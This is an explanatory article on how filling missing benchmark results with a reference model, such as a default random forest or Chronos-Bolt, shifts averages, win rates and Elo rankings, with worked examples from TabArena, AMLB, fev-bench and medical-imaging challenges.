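# How filling gaps with a reference model distorts comparisons between AI systems

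## How gaps arise and how a reference model fills them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators run several AI systems to compare them. The results form a table with a row for each system and a column for each task, and evaluators compute a ranking, called a leaderboard, from the table. Few of these tables are complete. A result can be missing because a program crashed, a model declined to answer, or nobody paid for the run. Evaluators can leave the cell empty or fill it with a substitute, a practice statisticians call imputation. The substitute may be a default value such as zero, or it may come from another model, called the reference model. If it comes from a reference model, part of the performance that the leaderboard reports for one system is actually the reference model's.

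Evaluators usually turn a table of scores into a ranking by averaging each row and sorting the averages. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, call averaging the default choice among practitioners. Averaging works poorly when tasks use different scales, such as percent correct on one and error in degrees on another, so some evaluators count wins or ranks task by task instead. With either method, the comparison is fair only if the systems were tested on the same tasks. For example, an average over the easy half of a benchmark isn't comparable to an average over all of it.

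Most pairings of a model with a benchmark have no published score. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 4,493 of the table's 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the least data. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but the table was still only 23.3% full. The published scores are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks.

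### Why cells are empty

Cost explains many of the gaps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, put the cost of running one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, through one question set, Humanity's Last Exam, at about $2,200. Himmi and colleagues also attribute gaps to private systems that outsiders cannot run and to benchmarks too large for the available computers.

Other runs start but do not finish. *AMLB* (2022) compares AutoML frameworks, programs that choose and train a prediction model without human help, and sorts their failures into four groups: memory, time, awkward properties of the data, and bugs. Most failures were due to memory or time. Some models are not run on certain datasets at all because their design limits the data they can take. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictions from spreadsheet-like data, ran the model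 TabPFNv2 only on datasets with at most 10,000 training rows, 500 features and 10 classes, so the benchmark has no TabPFNv2 results for larger datasets.

A cell can also be empty even when the system produced an output. When a model has trained on the test data (leakage), its score may reflect memory more than skill, and the forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) discards such scores. When a free-text answer or search result has no score, the reason is usually that no human has graded it.

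Refusals are a newer and large source of gaps. In June 2026, Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked many biology, chemistry and cybersecurity prompts before they reached Claude Fable 5. Evaluators could count a blocked prompt as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the testing company Vals AI's results under both methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when they counted as failures. Opus 4.8's answers account for the 37.6-point difference.

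### Three kinds of missingness

The safe way to handle a gap depends on why it is there. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed when an analyst can ignore the cause, and statisticians now distinguish three cases based on his work. The definitions below follow Stef van Buuren's textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*; the evaluation examples are illustrations.

Results are **missing completely at random** when every cell has the same chance of being empty. For example, a server fault might delete results at random, regardless of system or task. The average of the remaining scores is then a less precise but still unbiased estimate.

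Results are called **missing at random** when the chance of a gap depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose a program often runs out of memory on large datasets, but crashes are random among datasets of equal size. The evaluator knows every dataset's size, so they can use results from the large datasets where the program finished to estimate results for those where it crashed. This works only if the program finished on some large datasets. With a hard size limit like TabPFNv2's, there are no results above the limit, so any number filled in there is extrapolation.

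Results are **missing not at random** when the chance of a gap still depends on something unrecorded, often the missing score itself. A coding system may run out of time on exactly the problems it cannot solve, or a developer may publish only its favorable test results.

These last gaps do the most damage. For example, a system that scores 90 on each of five easy tasks and would score 40 on each of five hard ones has a true average of 65. If a server fault deletes three results at random, the expected average of the other seven is still 65. If the system instead crashes on three of the hard tasks, the remaining scores average 75.7. Crashing has raised its average by almost eleven points, and readers can't detect the error from the seven scores alone.

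*AMLB* found that "failures do not occur at random". They correlated with dataset size and class imbalance (some categories having far fewer examples than others), which may correlate with difficulty. A framework that failed on the harder tasks would therefore get a better average if the evaluators ignored its gaps. Filling the gaps with the framework's own average on the tasks it completed has the same flaw.

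### Three roles of a reference model

A reference model can enter a comparison in three ways, and they distort it by different mechanisms.

A reference model can supply the missing score. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which reuses TabArena's published results, fills gaps with the score of a default random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The paper also lists the percentage filled for each entry, so readers can see which entries include random forest scores. Filling gaps this way at first distorts only the results of the systems that have them, and the distortion grows with the number of gaps.

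A reference model can grade the answers. A language model acting as judge puts a score in every cell, so the table looks complete, but each score reflects the judge's preferences, possibly including a preference for its own answers. Readers can't detect this influence by counting empty cells.

The reference model can also be the opponent, often called the anchor, that evaluators compare every other model with. In that case, all the systems' own outputs are present, but the systems are not compared directly with one another. Evaluators infer that comparison from how each system did against the anchor.

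### The arithmetic of filling

For averaged scores the effect of a substitute follows from a short calculation. Let a benchmark have T tasks, and let p be the share on which a system has no result. The system completed (1 − p)T tasks with an average of s, so its own scores add up to (1 − p)T × s. The reference fills the other pT cells. If it averages r on those tasks, it contributes pT × r. Adding the two sums and dividing by T gives

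reported score = (1 − p) × s + p × r

which is the same as s + p × (r − s). The score starts at the system's own average and travels a fraction p of the way to the reference's. That distance is the pull towards the reference.

Compare two incomplete systems with a complete system A, which scores 80:

| System | Own average (s) | Share missing (p) | Reference on the missing tasks (r) | Reported score |
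|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0% | – | 80 |
| B | 84 | 40% | 60 | 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 60 = 74.4 |
| C | 70 | 60% | 90 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 82 |

B drops from above A to below it, and C climbs from below A to above it. A single reference can cause both changes, because the r in the formula is the reference's average on the missing tasks only, and B and C can lack different ones. If C lacks exactly the tasks that B completed, a reference that averages 60 on B's gaps and 90 on C's would average 78 over the whole benchmark. So a reference weaker than A can still raise C's score above A's.

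Whether the filled average of 74.4 is unfair to B depends on m, the unknown average B would have scored on its missing tasks. B's complete average would be 50.4 + 0.4m, which exceeds A's 80 only if m is above 74. If m is 70, B's complete average is 78.4. The unfilled average of 84 is then 5.6 points too high and wrongly ranks B above A, while the filled average is 4 points too low but ranks them correctly. In general, the filled average differs from the complete average by p × (r − m), where p is the share of tasks missing and r is the reference model's average on those tasks. Filling causes no error when r equals m, and a reference model can fail to meet that condition whether it is strong or weak overall.

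A published result lets a reader check the formula. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a later Anthropic model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with two other Claude models serving as fallbacks when it refused. The fallbacks assisted on 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% with their help and 79.03% with those 23 tasks counted as failures, or 227 and 211 solved tasks. The assisted runs therefore solved 16 of the 23, or 69.6%. On the 244 tasks without assistance, Fable 5.1 solved 211, or 86.5%. With p at 23/267, the formula combines 86.5% and 69.6% into 85.0%, which matches the published score. The same run yields 86.5%, 85.0% or 79.0%, depending on whether the evaluator drops the gaps, fills them with a reference or fills them with zero.

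*fev-bench* reports a skill score, the percentage by which a model reduces forecasting error relative to a simple baseline, and computes it from a geometric mean rather than a plain average. The weights p and 1 − p then apply to the logarithms of the errors, but substitute scores still pull a model's result toward the reference model's. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a forecasting model trained on data from eight of the benchmark's 100 tasks. Its skill score is 42.9% with its own forecasts and 42.2% after the benchmark's substitute scores replace those eight results.

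### Win rates, ratings and agreement between rankings

Many leaderboards rank systems by how often one beats another instead of by average score. The win rate of system j against system k is the share of tasks on which j does better, with a tie counted as half a win. The overall win rate of j is the average of its win rates against each opponent.

Filling changes win rates. On a filled task, the system has the reference's score, so the two tie, which counts as half a win. If system B beats the reference on 70% of the tasks it completed and has no scores for the other 40% of the benchmark, its win rate against the reference becomes 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%. Against every other opponent, B gets the reference's wins and losses on the filled tasks.

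An Elo rating, which chess players know, expresses the same information as a strength on a scale. If system j's rating is d points above system k's, the expected win rate of j against k is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, or ten wins for each loss. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies most such leaderboards for AI systems, estimates all the ratings together by finding the strengths that best fit the whole record of wins and losses. The record determines only the differences between ratings, so evaluators have to fix one rating by hand. Erickson and colleagues set their default random forest at 1000.

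The rating model fits all ratings together, so a substitute score also affects systems that have no gaps. If a score filled in for C beats A's score, A is recorded as losing to C, although C never produced the output. Ratings also depend on which systems are included, so *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* keeps the same 68 reference entries for every Elo figure it reports. The choice of ranking method matters less when every system has a result on every task. *fev-bench* uses this condition to prove that average rank, average win rate and Bradley–Terry ratings put the systems in the same order.

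Evaluators often use Kendall's tau to measure how much filling has changed a ranking. It is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

We can extend the example above with a fourth system, D, which has no gaps and scores 65. By their own averages, the four systems rank B, A, C, D. Filling only B's gaps changes the ranking to A, B, C, D. Of the six pairs of systems, five keep their order and one flips, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Filling C's gaps as well changes the ranking to C, A, B, D. Three of the six pairs are now flipped relative to the original ranking, so tau is zero.

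Tau weights every pair equally, wherever it stands in the ranking. A leaderboard of 20 systems has 190 pairs, so if filling the gaps swaps only the top two systems, tau is still 0.99.

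## Contests and tabular benchmarks: leaving gaps out or filling them with a weak model

The simplest way to deal with missing results is to average the ones that exist. Organizers of scientific contests have often done this, which lets a team climb the ranking by withholding its bad results. Evaluators can prevent this by filling each gap with a poor score, but they disagree about how poor it should be. On TabArena, the benchmark for spreadsheet-like data, the choice of substitute changes one well-known model's rank by about ten places.

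### Ignoring the gaps

Researchers in medical imaging compare their programs in public contests called challenges. Organizers release scans, teams submit their programs' outputs, and the organizers score the outputs against experts' annotations. Most tasks involve segmentation, which means outlining something in the scan, such as an organ or a tumor. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 150 contests held up to the end of 2016, which included 549 tasks. For 82% of the tasks, they found no information on how the organizers handled missing results.

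How much a gap matters depends on how the organizers compute the ranking. If they rank the teams on each scan and then average the ranks, they can put a team last on any scan it skipped. If they average the scores first and then rank the averages, they need a score for the skipped scan. The Dice coefficient, the most common measure for segmentation, has an obvious worst score because it runs from 0 (no overlap with the experts' outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are where they differ most, has no upper limit, so there is no obvious worst score to assign. Several contests instead left missing values out of the average.

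Suppose team A has a Dice coefficient of 0.85 on each of ten scans, while team B has 0.90 on eight and 0.40 on the other two. B's average over all ten is 0.80, so A wins. If B withholds its two bad outlines and the organizers ignore the gaps, B's average rises to 0.90 and B wins. If the organizers count the missing scans as zero, B's average falls to 0.72, which is lower than if it had submitted all ten.

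Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how often this trick would have worked, using the results of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have ranked first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In five of the tasks (9%), every team could have come first this way. These figures show what teams could have gained, not that any team cheated. A team can't see its Dice scores before it submits, so it would have to recognize its bad outlines by eye. But many margins were so small that a team might not have needed to withhold much. In one task, removing a single scan for every team could put any of 67% of the losing teams first, depending on which scan was removed.

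Ranking the teams scan by scan would close the loophole, but organizers rarely did it. Among tasks ranked on a single measure, 70% averaged scores across scans before ranking the teams, and only 1% ranked the teams on each scan first. However, averaging first gave more stable results. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the test scans at random and recomputed the rankings, the original winner stayed in first place more often with averaging. They advise organizers to weigh this stability against the better handling of gaps in scan-by-scan ranking, and they list the treatment of missing data as an open research question.

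Missing results can make a system look better than it is, even when nobody intends it. In 2019, Truong and colleagues published a comparison of six automated model-building programs on nearly 300 datasets. They limited each run to 15 minutes, chosen so that most programs would return a result on at least 70% of the datasets. *AMLB*, a benchmark of such programs, calls the resulting comparisons "uninterpretable" because the datasets without results were probably the hard ones.

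### Which substitute to use

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, knew of no guidance for evaluators on how to fill gaps, and noted that many benchmark authors don't report what they did. They collected the options in use and tested four of them on an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival. Each method had been trained and tested repeatedly on different splits of 18 datasets, and some runs had failed.

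One option is to give each failed run the worst possible score. Another is the method's own average over its completed runs on the same dataset. A compromise uses the method's own average if fewer than 20% of its runs failed, and the score of a random guess otherwise. The survival comparison had used this compromise, which has an awkward jump at the threshold. Nießl and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted formula that moves gradually from the method's average toward the random score as failures increase. If r is the share of failed runs, then for any method that does better than random,

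substitute = (1 − r) × own average + r × random score

The table below applies the four tested rules to a method with an average error of 0.15 on its completed runs. Error is the integrated Brier score, where 0 is perfect and a random guess gets 0.25.

| Rule | Substitute if 10% of runs fail | Substitute if 30% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Method's own average | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Random guess | 0.25 | 0.25 |
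| 20% threshold | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Weighted formula | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Nießl and colleagues combined the four rules with nine selections of datasets, two error measures and four ways of averaging, producing 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four came second in at least one. Changing the error measure or the datasets usually moved the rankings far more than changing the filling rule, though the filling rule still had a noticeable effect in many settings. Of the three alternatives to the threshold rule, using the method's own average tended to change the rankings most.

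The study is a single example, and many of its 13 methods performed about equally well, so small changes could reorder them. Its gaps also came from failed runs of methods that otherwise worked. The filling rule can change a system's rank much more when the system has no results on a third of the datasets.

### A constant predictor as a penalty

*AMLB* considered filling in missing scores with those of a random forest. The argument for this is that a framework could realistically include a random forest as a backup, so the filled-in score would show what a slightly better-built version might have achieved.

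They rejected the idea for two reasons. Training a forest of the size they used takes a long time on large datasets, so adding its score afterward would give unreliable frameworks a backup those frameworks had spent no time training. Many of the crashes were also so severe that a backup inside the framework would have crashed too.

The benchmark's developers instead filled gaps with a constant predictor, which ignores the input and gives the same answer every time. For a numerical target it predicts the average value in the training data, and for categories it predicts how often each one occurs there. The developers call this "very penalizing", since the constant predictor is often much worse than any framework that finishes. They consider the penalty fairer to reliable frameworks and hope it will encourage framework developers to build more of them. They made one exception, for an already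 fixed error in a version of the framework AutoGluon.

When a constant predictor fills the gap, a single crash can change which framework wins. For tasks with two categories, *AMLB* uses AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A constant predictor's AUC is always 0.5. Suppose a framework has an AUC of 0.90 on nine of a task's ten test splits and crashes on the tenth. With the constant predictor filling the gap, its average is 0.86, and it loses to a rival with 0.88 on all ten. With a random forest that scores 0.85, its average would be 0.895, and it would win. *AMLB* limits the damage by ranking the frameworks on each task and then averaging the ranks, so a framework that crashes on every split of a task can do no worse there than last place.

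The rules also create different incentives. A system gains from a gap whenever its own result would have been worse than the substitute. If evaluators ignore gaps, a gap helps on any task where the system would score below its own average. If they fill gaps with a random forest's results, a gap helps wherever the system would do worse than the forest. If they use a constant predictor, a gap almost never helps, because a working system rarely does worse than a constant guess.

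### TabArena: filling with a default random forest

Erickson and colleagues compared 16 models on 51 datasets and filled gaps with the random forest that *AMLB* had rejected. Their ranking has 44 entries. Most models have three: one with default settings, one with tuned settings, and an ensemble of several tuned versions.

Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, could not run on all 51 datasets. Both are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one without lengthy training. TabPFNv2 could run on 33 datasets. Of the other 18, 15 had too many rows and three had too many columns. TabICL could run on 36. Two of the other 15 had too many columns, and 13 were regression tasks, which TabICL cannot do because they require predicting a number and it can only predict categories.

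The paper's main leaderboard leaves out TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and separate rankings cover the datasets that each could handle. An appendix ranks all the models on all 51 datasets, in the format that the live leaderboard used at the time. Where TabPFNv2 or TabICL had no result, Erickson and colleagues gave it the score of a random forest with default settings. They describe this forest as fast and "sufficiently but not unreasonably weak", and say they chose it to penalize models that can't handle every dataset.

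In the filled ranking, the tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 is 11th by Elo rating, with 1414 points. The leader, a neural network called RealMLP, has 1569. Yet TabPFNv2 has the most first places, 11 compared with RealMLP's one, and the best harmonic mean rank, an average that gives most weight to top positions. On the 33 datasets it could run on, TabPFNv2 came first overall, and Erickson and colleagues report that it beat related approaches "by a large margin".

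The published figures are enough to estimate how much of the result belongs to the forest. The tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 has an average rank of 14.9 over 51 datasets, so its ranks add up to about 760. The default forest's average rank is 33.1. If the forest did about as well as usual on the 18 filled datasets, those contributed 18 × 33.1, or about 596. The remaining 164 came from TabPFNv2's own 33 results, so its own average rank was

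(14.9 × 51 − 33.1 × 18) / 33 ≈ 5

The same method works for the harmonic mean rank, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/rank. A first place adds 1 to the sum of 1/rank and a 33rd place adds only 0.03, so the filled datasets add almost nothing.

| Tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 | Filled ranking, 51 datasets | Own results, 33 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 14.9 | about 5 |
| Harmonic mean rank | 3.1 | about 2.1 |
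| Share of first places | 22% | 33% |

The forest therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of TabPFNv2's reported average rank. The estimate depends on how the forest did on those 18 datasets. TabPFNv2's own average would be 6.1 if the forest's average rank there was 31, and 3.9 if it was 35, both far better than the reported 14.9.

A second table, a filled ranking for the 38 classification datasets alone, provides a check. TabArena developer Lennart Purucker included it in *New LBs*, a set of changes to the live leaderboard's files. In that ranking, TabPFNv2 has an average rank of 14.7 with 12 datasets filled, and the forest has 34.8. The same calculation gives TabPFNv2 an average rank of 5.4 on the 26 datasets it ran on.

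The classification table also shows the forest's effect on TabICL. Without the regression tasks, only 5% of TabICL's results are substitutes, compared with 29% in the full ranking. Its Elo rating is 1530 instead of 1388, and it rises from 14th place to fifth. The mix of datasets also changed, so filling doesn't explain the whole difference. TabDPT, a foundation model with no gaps, lost 59 points between the two tables. But TabICL's gain of 142 points is much larger than the changes for the top three entries in the full ranking, which were 22 points or less.

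### Two questions in one score

A good argument for the penalty is that someone who wants one model for every table needs to know that TabPFNv2 can't process 18 of these 51 datasets. A ranking based only on the datasets it can run would hide that. The developers had little obvious reason to treat TabPFNv2 harshly. Two of them, Purucker and Frank Hutter, helped create it, and Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. A third, David Holzmüller, worked on both RealMLP, which leads the filled ranking, and TabICL, which the rule pushes down.

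Filling gaps with a random forest also makes more sense in TabArena than it would have in *AMLB*, because TabPFNv2's limits are known in advance. A user can check the size of a table and switch to another model, whereas *AMLB*'s gaps came from crashes, which users can't easily plan for. The forest adds little training time, since it takes about 0.4 seconds per 1,000 rows, against roughly 3,000 seconds for the tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2.

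A well-informed user would not switch to the default forest, which ranks 37th of the 44 entries. CatBoost builds its decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. With default settings, it needs about seven seconds per 1,000 rows and has an average rank of 14.0. If CatBoost filled the 18 gaps and ranked there as it usually does, TabPFNv2's average rank would be about 8.2, slightly better than RealMLP's 8.5. If a constant predictor filled them and came last each time, TabPFNv2's average rank would be about 18.7. These are rough estimates, because changing the substitute would also shift the other entries' ranks a little. TabPFNv2's own results are the same whether the forest, CatBoost or a constant predictor fills the gaps, but its position ranges from about first to well outside the top ten.

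A filled score is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is on the datasets it can handle. To measure that, evaluators need to compare all the models on those datasets. The filled score measures how good the model is together with a particular fallback, which is useful only if people would use that fallback. Even then, the comparison isn't quite fair to the other entries. TabPFNv2 with CatBoost combines two models, chosen by dataset size, and RealMLP might also improve if another model handled the datasets that suit it least.

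Neither approach shows how TabPFNv2 would have done on the 18 datasets it could not run. To match RealMLP's average rank over the whole benchmark, it would have needed to average about 15th place on them, which is much worse than its fifth place elsewhere but much better than the forest's 33rd. Its results on the other datasets are weak evidence of how it would have done, because all 18 exceed its size limits.

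The ranking method adds to the penalty. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary models to TabArena's leaderboard to test which kinds of results its measures favour. A model that came sixth on every dataset would rank first by Elo and by average rank, while one that came first on more than half the datasets and last on the others would miss the top ten on four of the five main measures. The exception is the harmonic mean rank, the measure on which TabPFNv2 does best in the filled ranking. Filling a specialist's gaps with a weak model's scores gives the specialist a similar mix of very good and very bad results, which Elo penalises heavily.

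Tschalzev and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a model is a reliable default and whether it does something that no other model can. They call a model irreplaceable on a dataset if a statistical test shows that it beats every other model there. Compared with the models available before it, TabPFNv2 would have been irreplaceable on 17 of the 51 datasets, which they call the first big breakthrough for foundation models. RealMLP, which came first in TabArena's original ranking, is irreplaceable on none when compared with the models of 2026, and it matches the best model on only two. Its strength is rarely doing badly. A reader who saw only the Elo ratings would think RealMLP was the more important advance.

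### Practice in 2026

By June 2026, the live TabArena leaderboard covered 27 models on the same 51 datasets, still with Elo as its main measure. Its data folders originally held rankings with gaps filled in for all datasets, for classification and for regression. The later files in LennartPurucker's comparison include separate rankings, marked as having no imputation, for all 51 datasets, the 36 smaller ones, the 15 larger ones and the 33 that TabPFNv2 can run. The ranking for all 51 datasets has 51 entries and the one for the 33 has 56, which suggests that a model appears only where it has a complete set of results.

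Separate rankings like these show how well a model performs on the datasets it can run on, without a random forest's scores raising or lowering its result. But a model that runs on only some datasets is missing from the overall ranking, so readers have to know which subset to look at. Researchers who reuse TabArena's results still fill gaps with the random forest, as *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* does. The forecasting benchmark fev-bench has a similar rule but uses a stronger reference model.

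Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, published two rankings from their benchmark of 94 biomedical datasets, where timeouts, memory errors and crashes had left gaps. For the first, they filled each gap with the default random forest's score on the same dataset and marked the affected entries with hatching in their chart. For the second, they used only the 79 datasets without gaps. The same nine models lead both rankings, with two later versions of TabPFN, RealTabPFNv2.5 and TabPFNv2.5, in first and second place.

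This agreement is useful because the two methods are likely to err in opposite directions. The foundation models failed more often on large datasets with many columns, so dropping those datasets probably overstates their performance. Filling the gaps with a weak forest probably understates it, since they usually beat the forest. The foundation models lead either way, although the margins among the top models are within the statistical uncertainty. The test was also mild, because the forest had only about a third as much weight as in TabArena. TabPFNv2.5 lacked results on 11 of the 94 datasets, or 12%, while TabPFNv2 lacked 35% in TabArena.

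Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of missing results. When a model ran out of memory on their standard 24-gigabyte graphics processors, they reran it on 80-gigabyte ones to see whether the rankings changed. For some comparisons, they also used a milder substitute. If the tuned version of a model had no result, they used the score of its default version, and used the random forest's score only if that was missing too.

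## fev-bench: replacing contaminated results with a strong model's scores

A forecasting model can return a forecast for every task and still lack a usable result, because it may have seen the test data in training. When a model crashes, *fev-bench* replaces its result with the score of a weak baseline, much as TabArena does with its random forest. If the model trained on a task's data, *fev-bench* instead replaces its score with that of a much stronger model.

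The benchmark has 100 tasks built from 96 datasets, including ones on electricity demand, shop sales, hospital admissions and server load. For each future value, a model forecasts nine quantiles, from the value the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to the value it should fall below 90% of the time. The main error measure, scaled quantile loss, penalizes inaccurate quantiles and divides the error by how much the series usually changes from one season to the next, so that series with large and small values count equally.

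Nine of the 21 models in the current results are pretrained. They learned from large collections of time series and are supposed to forecast new ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The test is valid only if the series are new to the model.

### Two rules for two kinds of gap

When a model crashes or exceeds the six-hour time limit, it gets the score of Seasonal Naive, which repeats the last season. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, for example, Seasonal Naive predicts that next Monday's sales will match last Monday's. The current results include 15 such failures, 11 of them from three statistical methods that ran out of time.

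The developers rely on submitters to disclose leakage. Anyone submitting a pretrained model must report, for each task, whether its training data included any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, the model gets Chronos-Bolt (Base)'s score on that task. The developers describe Chronos-Bolt (Base) as the strongest fully zero-shot univariate model when the benchmark was released. A univariate model forecasts each series on its own. TiRex, another univariate model, scored much higher but was not fully zero-shot because it had a reported overlap on one task.

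Chronos-Bolt supplies 56 results in the current table, and Seasonal Naive supplies 15. Half of the 56 replace results from Salesforce's Moirai-2.0. Another ten replace results from Google's TimesFM-2.5, eight each from IBM's FlowState and Datadog's Toto-1.0, and one each from TiRex and Sundial. *fev-bench*'s public leaderboard shows each model's percentage of leaked and failed tasks, and its table of individual results marks the two kinds of substitute in different colors.

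The alternative would be to drop the leaked tasks. If they were dropped only for the affected model, its average would cover a different set of tasks from the other models' averages. The benchmark's proof that different ranking methods give the same order would also no longer apply, because it requires a complete table.

Dropping contaminated tasks for every model keeps the comparison fair, but it lets one model's training data shrink the benchmark for all. The *fev-bench* paper says that Moirai-2.0's training data overlaps with so many tasks that dropping them would remove a large part of the benchmark. More tasks would also be lost as new models arrived. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the datasets behind 22 published forecasting models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of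 them.

The developers chose a strong substitute because it removes leaked scores "without heavily penalizing the submitted model". The choice of substitute makes a large difference for a model with many leaked tasks. Moirai-2.0, which has 28, has a win rate of 67.4%. That would have been roughly 54% if Seasonal Naive, whose own win rate is about 20%, had filled the gaps. This estimate assumes that Chronos-Bolt does about equally well on those 28 tasks and on the rest. A 13-point penalty would give submitters a strong reason not to report the overlap.

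The choice of substitute raises a conflict of interest. All eight of the benchmark paper's authors did the work at Amazon, which also made Chronos-Bolt and the leading model, Chronos-2. Every rival with reported leakage is therefore scored partly on an Amazon model's forecasts. Chronos-Bolt now ranks eighth by win rate, and of the eight other pretrained models only Sundial ranks below it. Substituting its scores therefore tends to lower those of Chronos-2's closest competitors, but the effect is small because they have few leaked tasks.

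### How filling changes the two scores

The baseline for the skill score is Seasonal Naive, the same model that fills in for crashes. A crash therefore counts as no improvement over the baseline on that task.

Replacing a model's failed results with Seasonal Naive's scores usually hurts the model, but it can help a very bad one. The statistical method AutoETS has a skill score of −26.8%, which means its errors are larger on average than Seasonal Naive's. On the 97 tasks it completed, its skill score is −27.7%. The substituted scores for the three tasks it failed raised its skill score by about one percentage point. They probably lowered its win rate, though, because AutoETS wins 33.0% of its comparisons and Seasonal Naive wins only 19.6%.

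Replacing a model's contaminated results with Chronos-Bolt's pulls its skill score towards Chronos-Bolt's 38.9%. TimesFM-2.5 scores 43.0% on the tasks where no model other than Moirai-2.0 has reported leakage, and 42.2% on all tasks when Chronos-Bolt's scores are used for the other ten. If Seasonal Naive's scores were used for those ten instead, TimesFM-2.5 would score 39.7%.

In the win rates, a filled model ties with the reference and with every other model filled on the same task. The clearest case is a wind-power task from a 2022 competition, with data at ten-minute intervals. In *fev-bench*'s public table of individual results, last updated in October 2025, five of the 15 models have Chronos-Bolt's score on this task, so six models share one result. Chronos-2 did better than Chronos-Bolt, so it gets six wins from a single comparison. TabPFN-TS, a tabular model adapted to forecasting,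 did worse and gets six losses. The six tied models each beat the same eight opponents and get half a win for each of their five ties, which gives them a win rate of 10.5 out of 14, or 75%.

Ties also affect the reference model's own win rate. Chronos-Bolt has 56 ties with filled results among its 2,000 comparisons (20 opponents on 100 tasks), and they contribute 1.4 points to its win rate of 67.0%. The rate would have been 68.4% if it had won all 56 and 65.6% if it had lost them all.

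The benchmark's confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty about how a model would have scored on a leaked task if it had not trained on the data. The developers compute the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 100 tasks at random, which shows how much a result depends on the choice of tasks. But each sample uses filled scores as if they were the model's own.

### A check with ten tasks removed

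To test whether the filling affects its conclusions, *fev-bench* recomputes the scores without Moirai-2.0 and without the ten tasks on which leakage was reported for any other model. The 11 models it lists rank in the same order on the remaining 90 tasks as on all 100, by both win rate and skill score.

The results also allow a test of the filling formula from the first section, which weights the model's own average and the reference's by the share of tasks each one covers. Chronos-Bolt's win rate is 68.1% on all 100 tasks and on the 90 clean ones, so it must also be about 68.1% on the ten that were dropped. For TimesFM-2.5, which wins 81.2% on the clean tasks, the formula gives

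0.9 × 81.2 + 0.1 × 68.1 = 79.9

which is the published figure.

| Model | Share filled | Win rate on 90 clean tasks | Predicted for 100 tasks | Published for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10% | 81.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| FlowState | 8% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 8% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

For TimesFM-2.5, the formula should match the 90-task average apart from rounding, because Chronos-Bolt's score had replaced the model's own on all ten dropped tasks. FlowState and Toto-1.0 had their own results on two of the ten, which the 90-task average leaves out. The formula is therefore only an approximation for these models, but it is within 0.2 points for both.

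The unchanged order is weaker evidence than it seems, because filling could hardly have changed it. The formula implies that filling moved TimesFM-2.5 by 1.3 points and the other two models by about half a point, while most neighbors in the ranking are more than two points apart. The choice of tasks mattered about as much as filling. Removing the ten tasks raised TabPFN-TS's win rate from 70.6% to 71.6%, even though it had no leaked tasks.

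The gaps between models did change. TiRex leads TimesFM-2.5 by 3.4 points of win rate on all tasks but by only 2.0 on the clean ones, and its lead in skill score shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. Chronos-2's lead over TimesFM-2.5 also falls, from 11.4 points of win rate to 9.6. Chronos-2 remains well ahead, so its first place doesn't depend on the filling.

### Moirai-2.0, the model left out

The check excludes Moirai-2.0, the model for which filling matters most. Moirai-2.0 scores 67.4% and Chronos-Bolt 67.0%, but 28% of Moirai-2.0's results come from Chronos-Bolt. The filling might have produced this near-tie.

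Filling made the small gap between the two models slightly smaller. On the 28 filled tasks, the two models have identical errors and so identical win rates. The whole 0.4-point difference therefore comes from the other 72 tasks, where Moirai-2.0's lead must average 0.4/0.72, or about 0.6 points. If Moirai-2.0 had led by ten points on those tasks, it would still lead by 7.2 in the published ranking.

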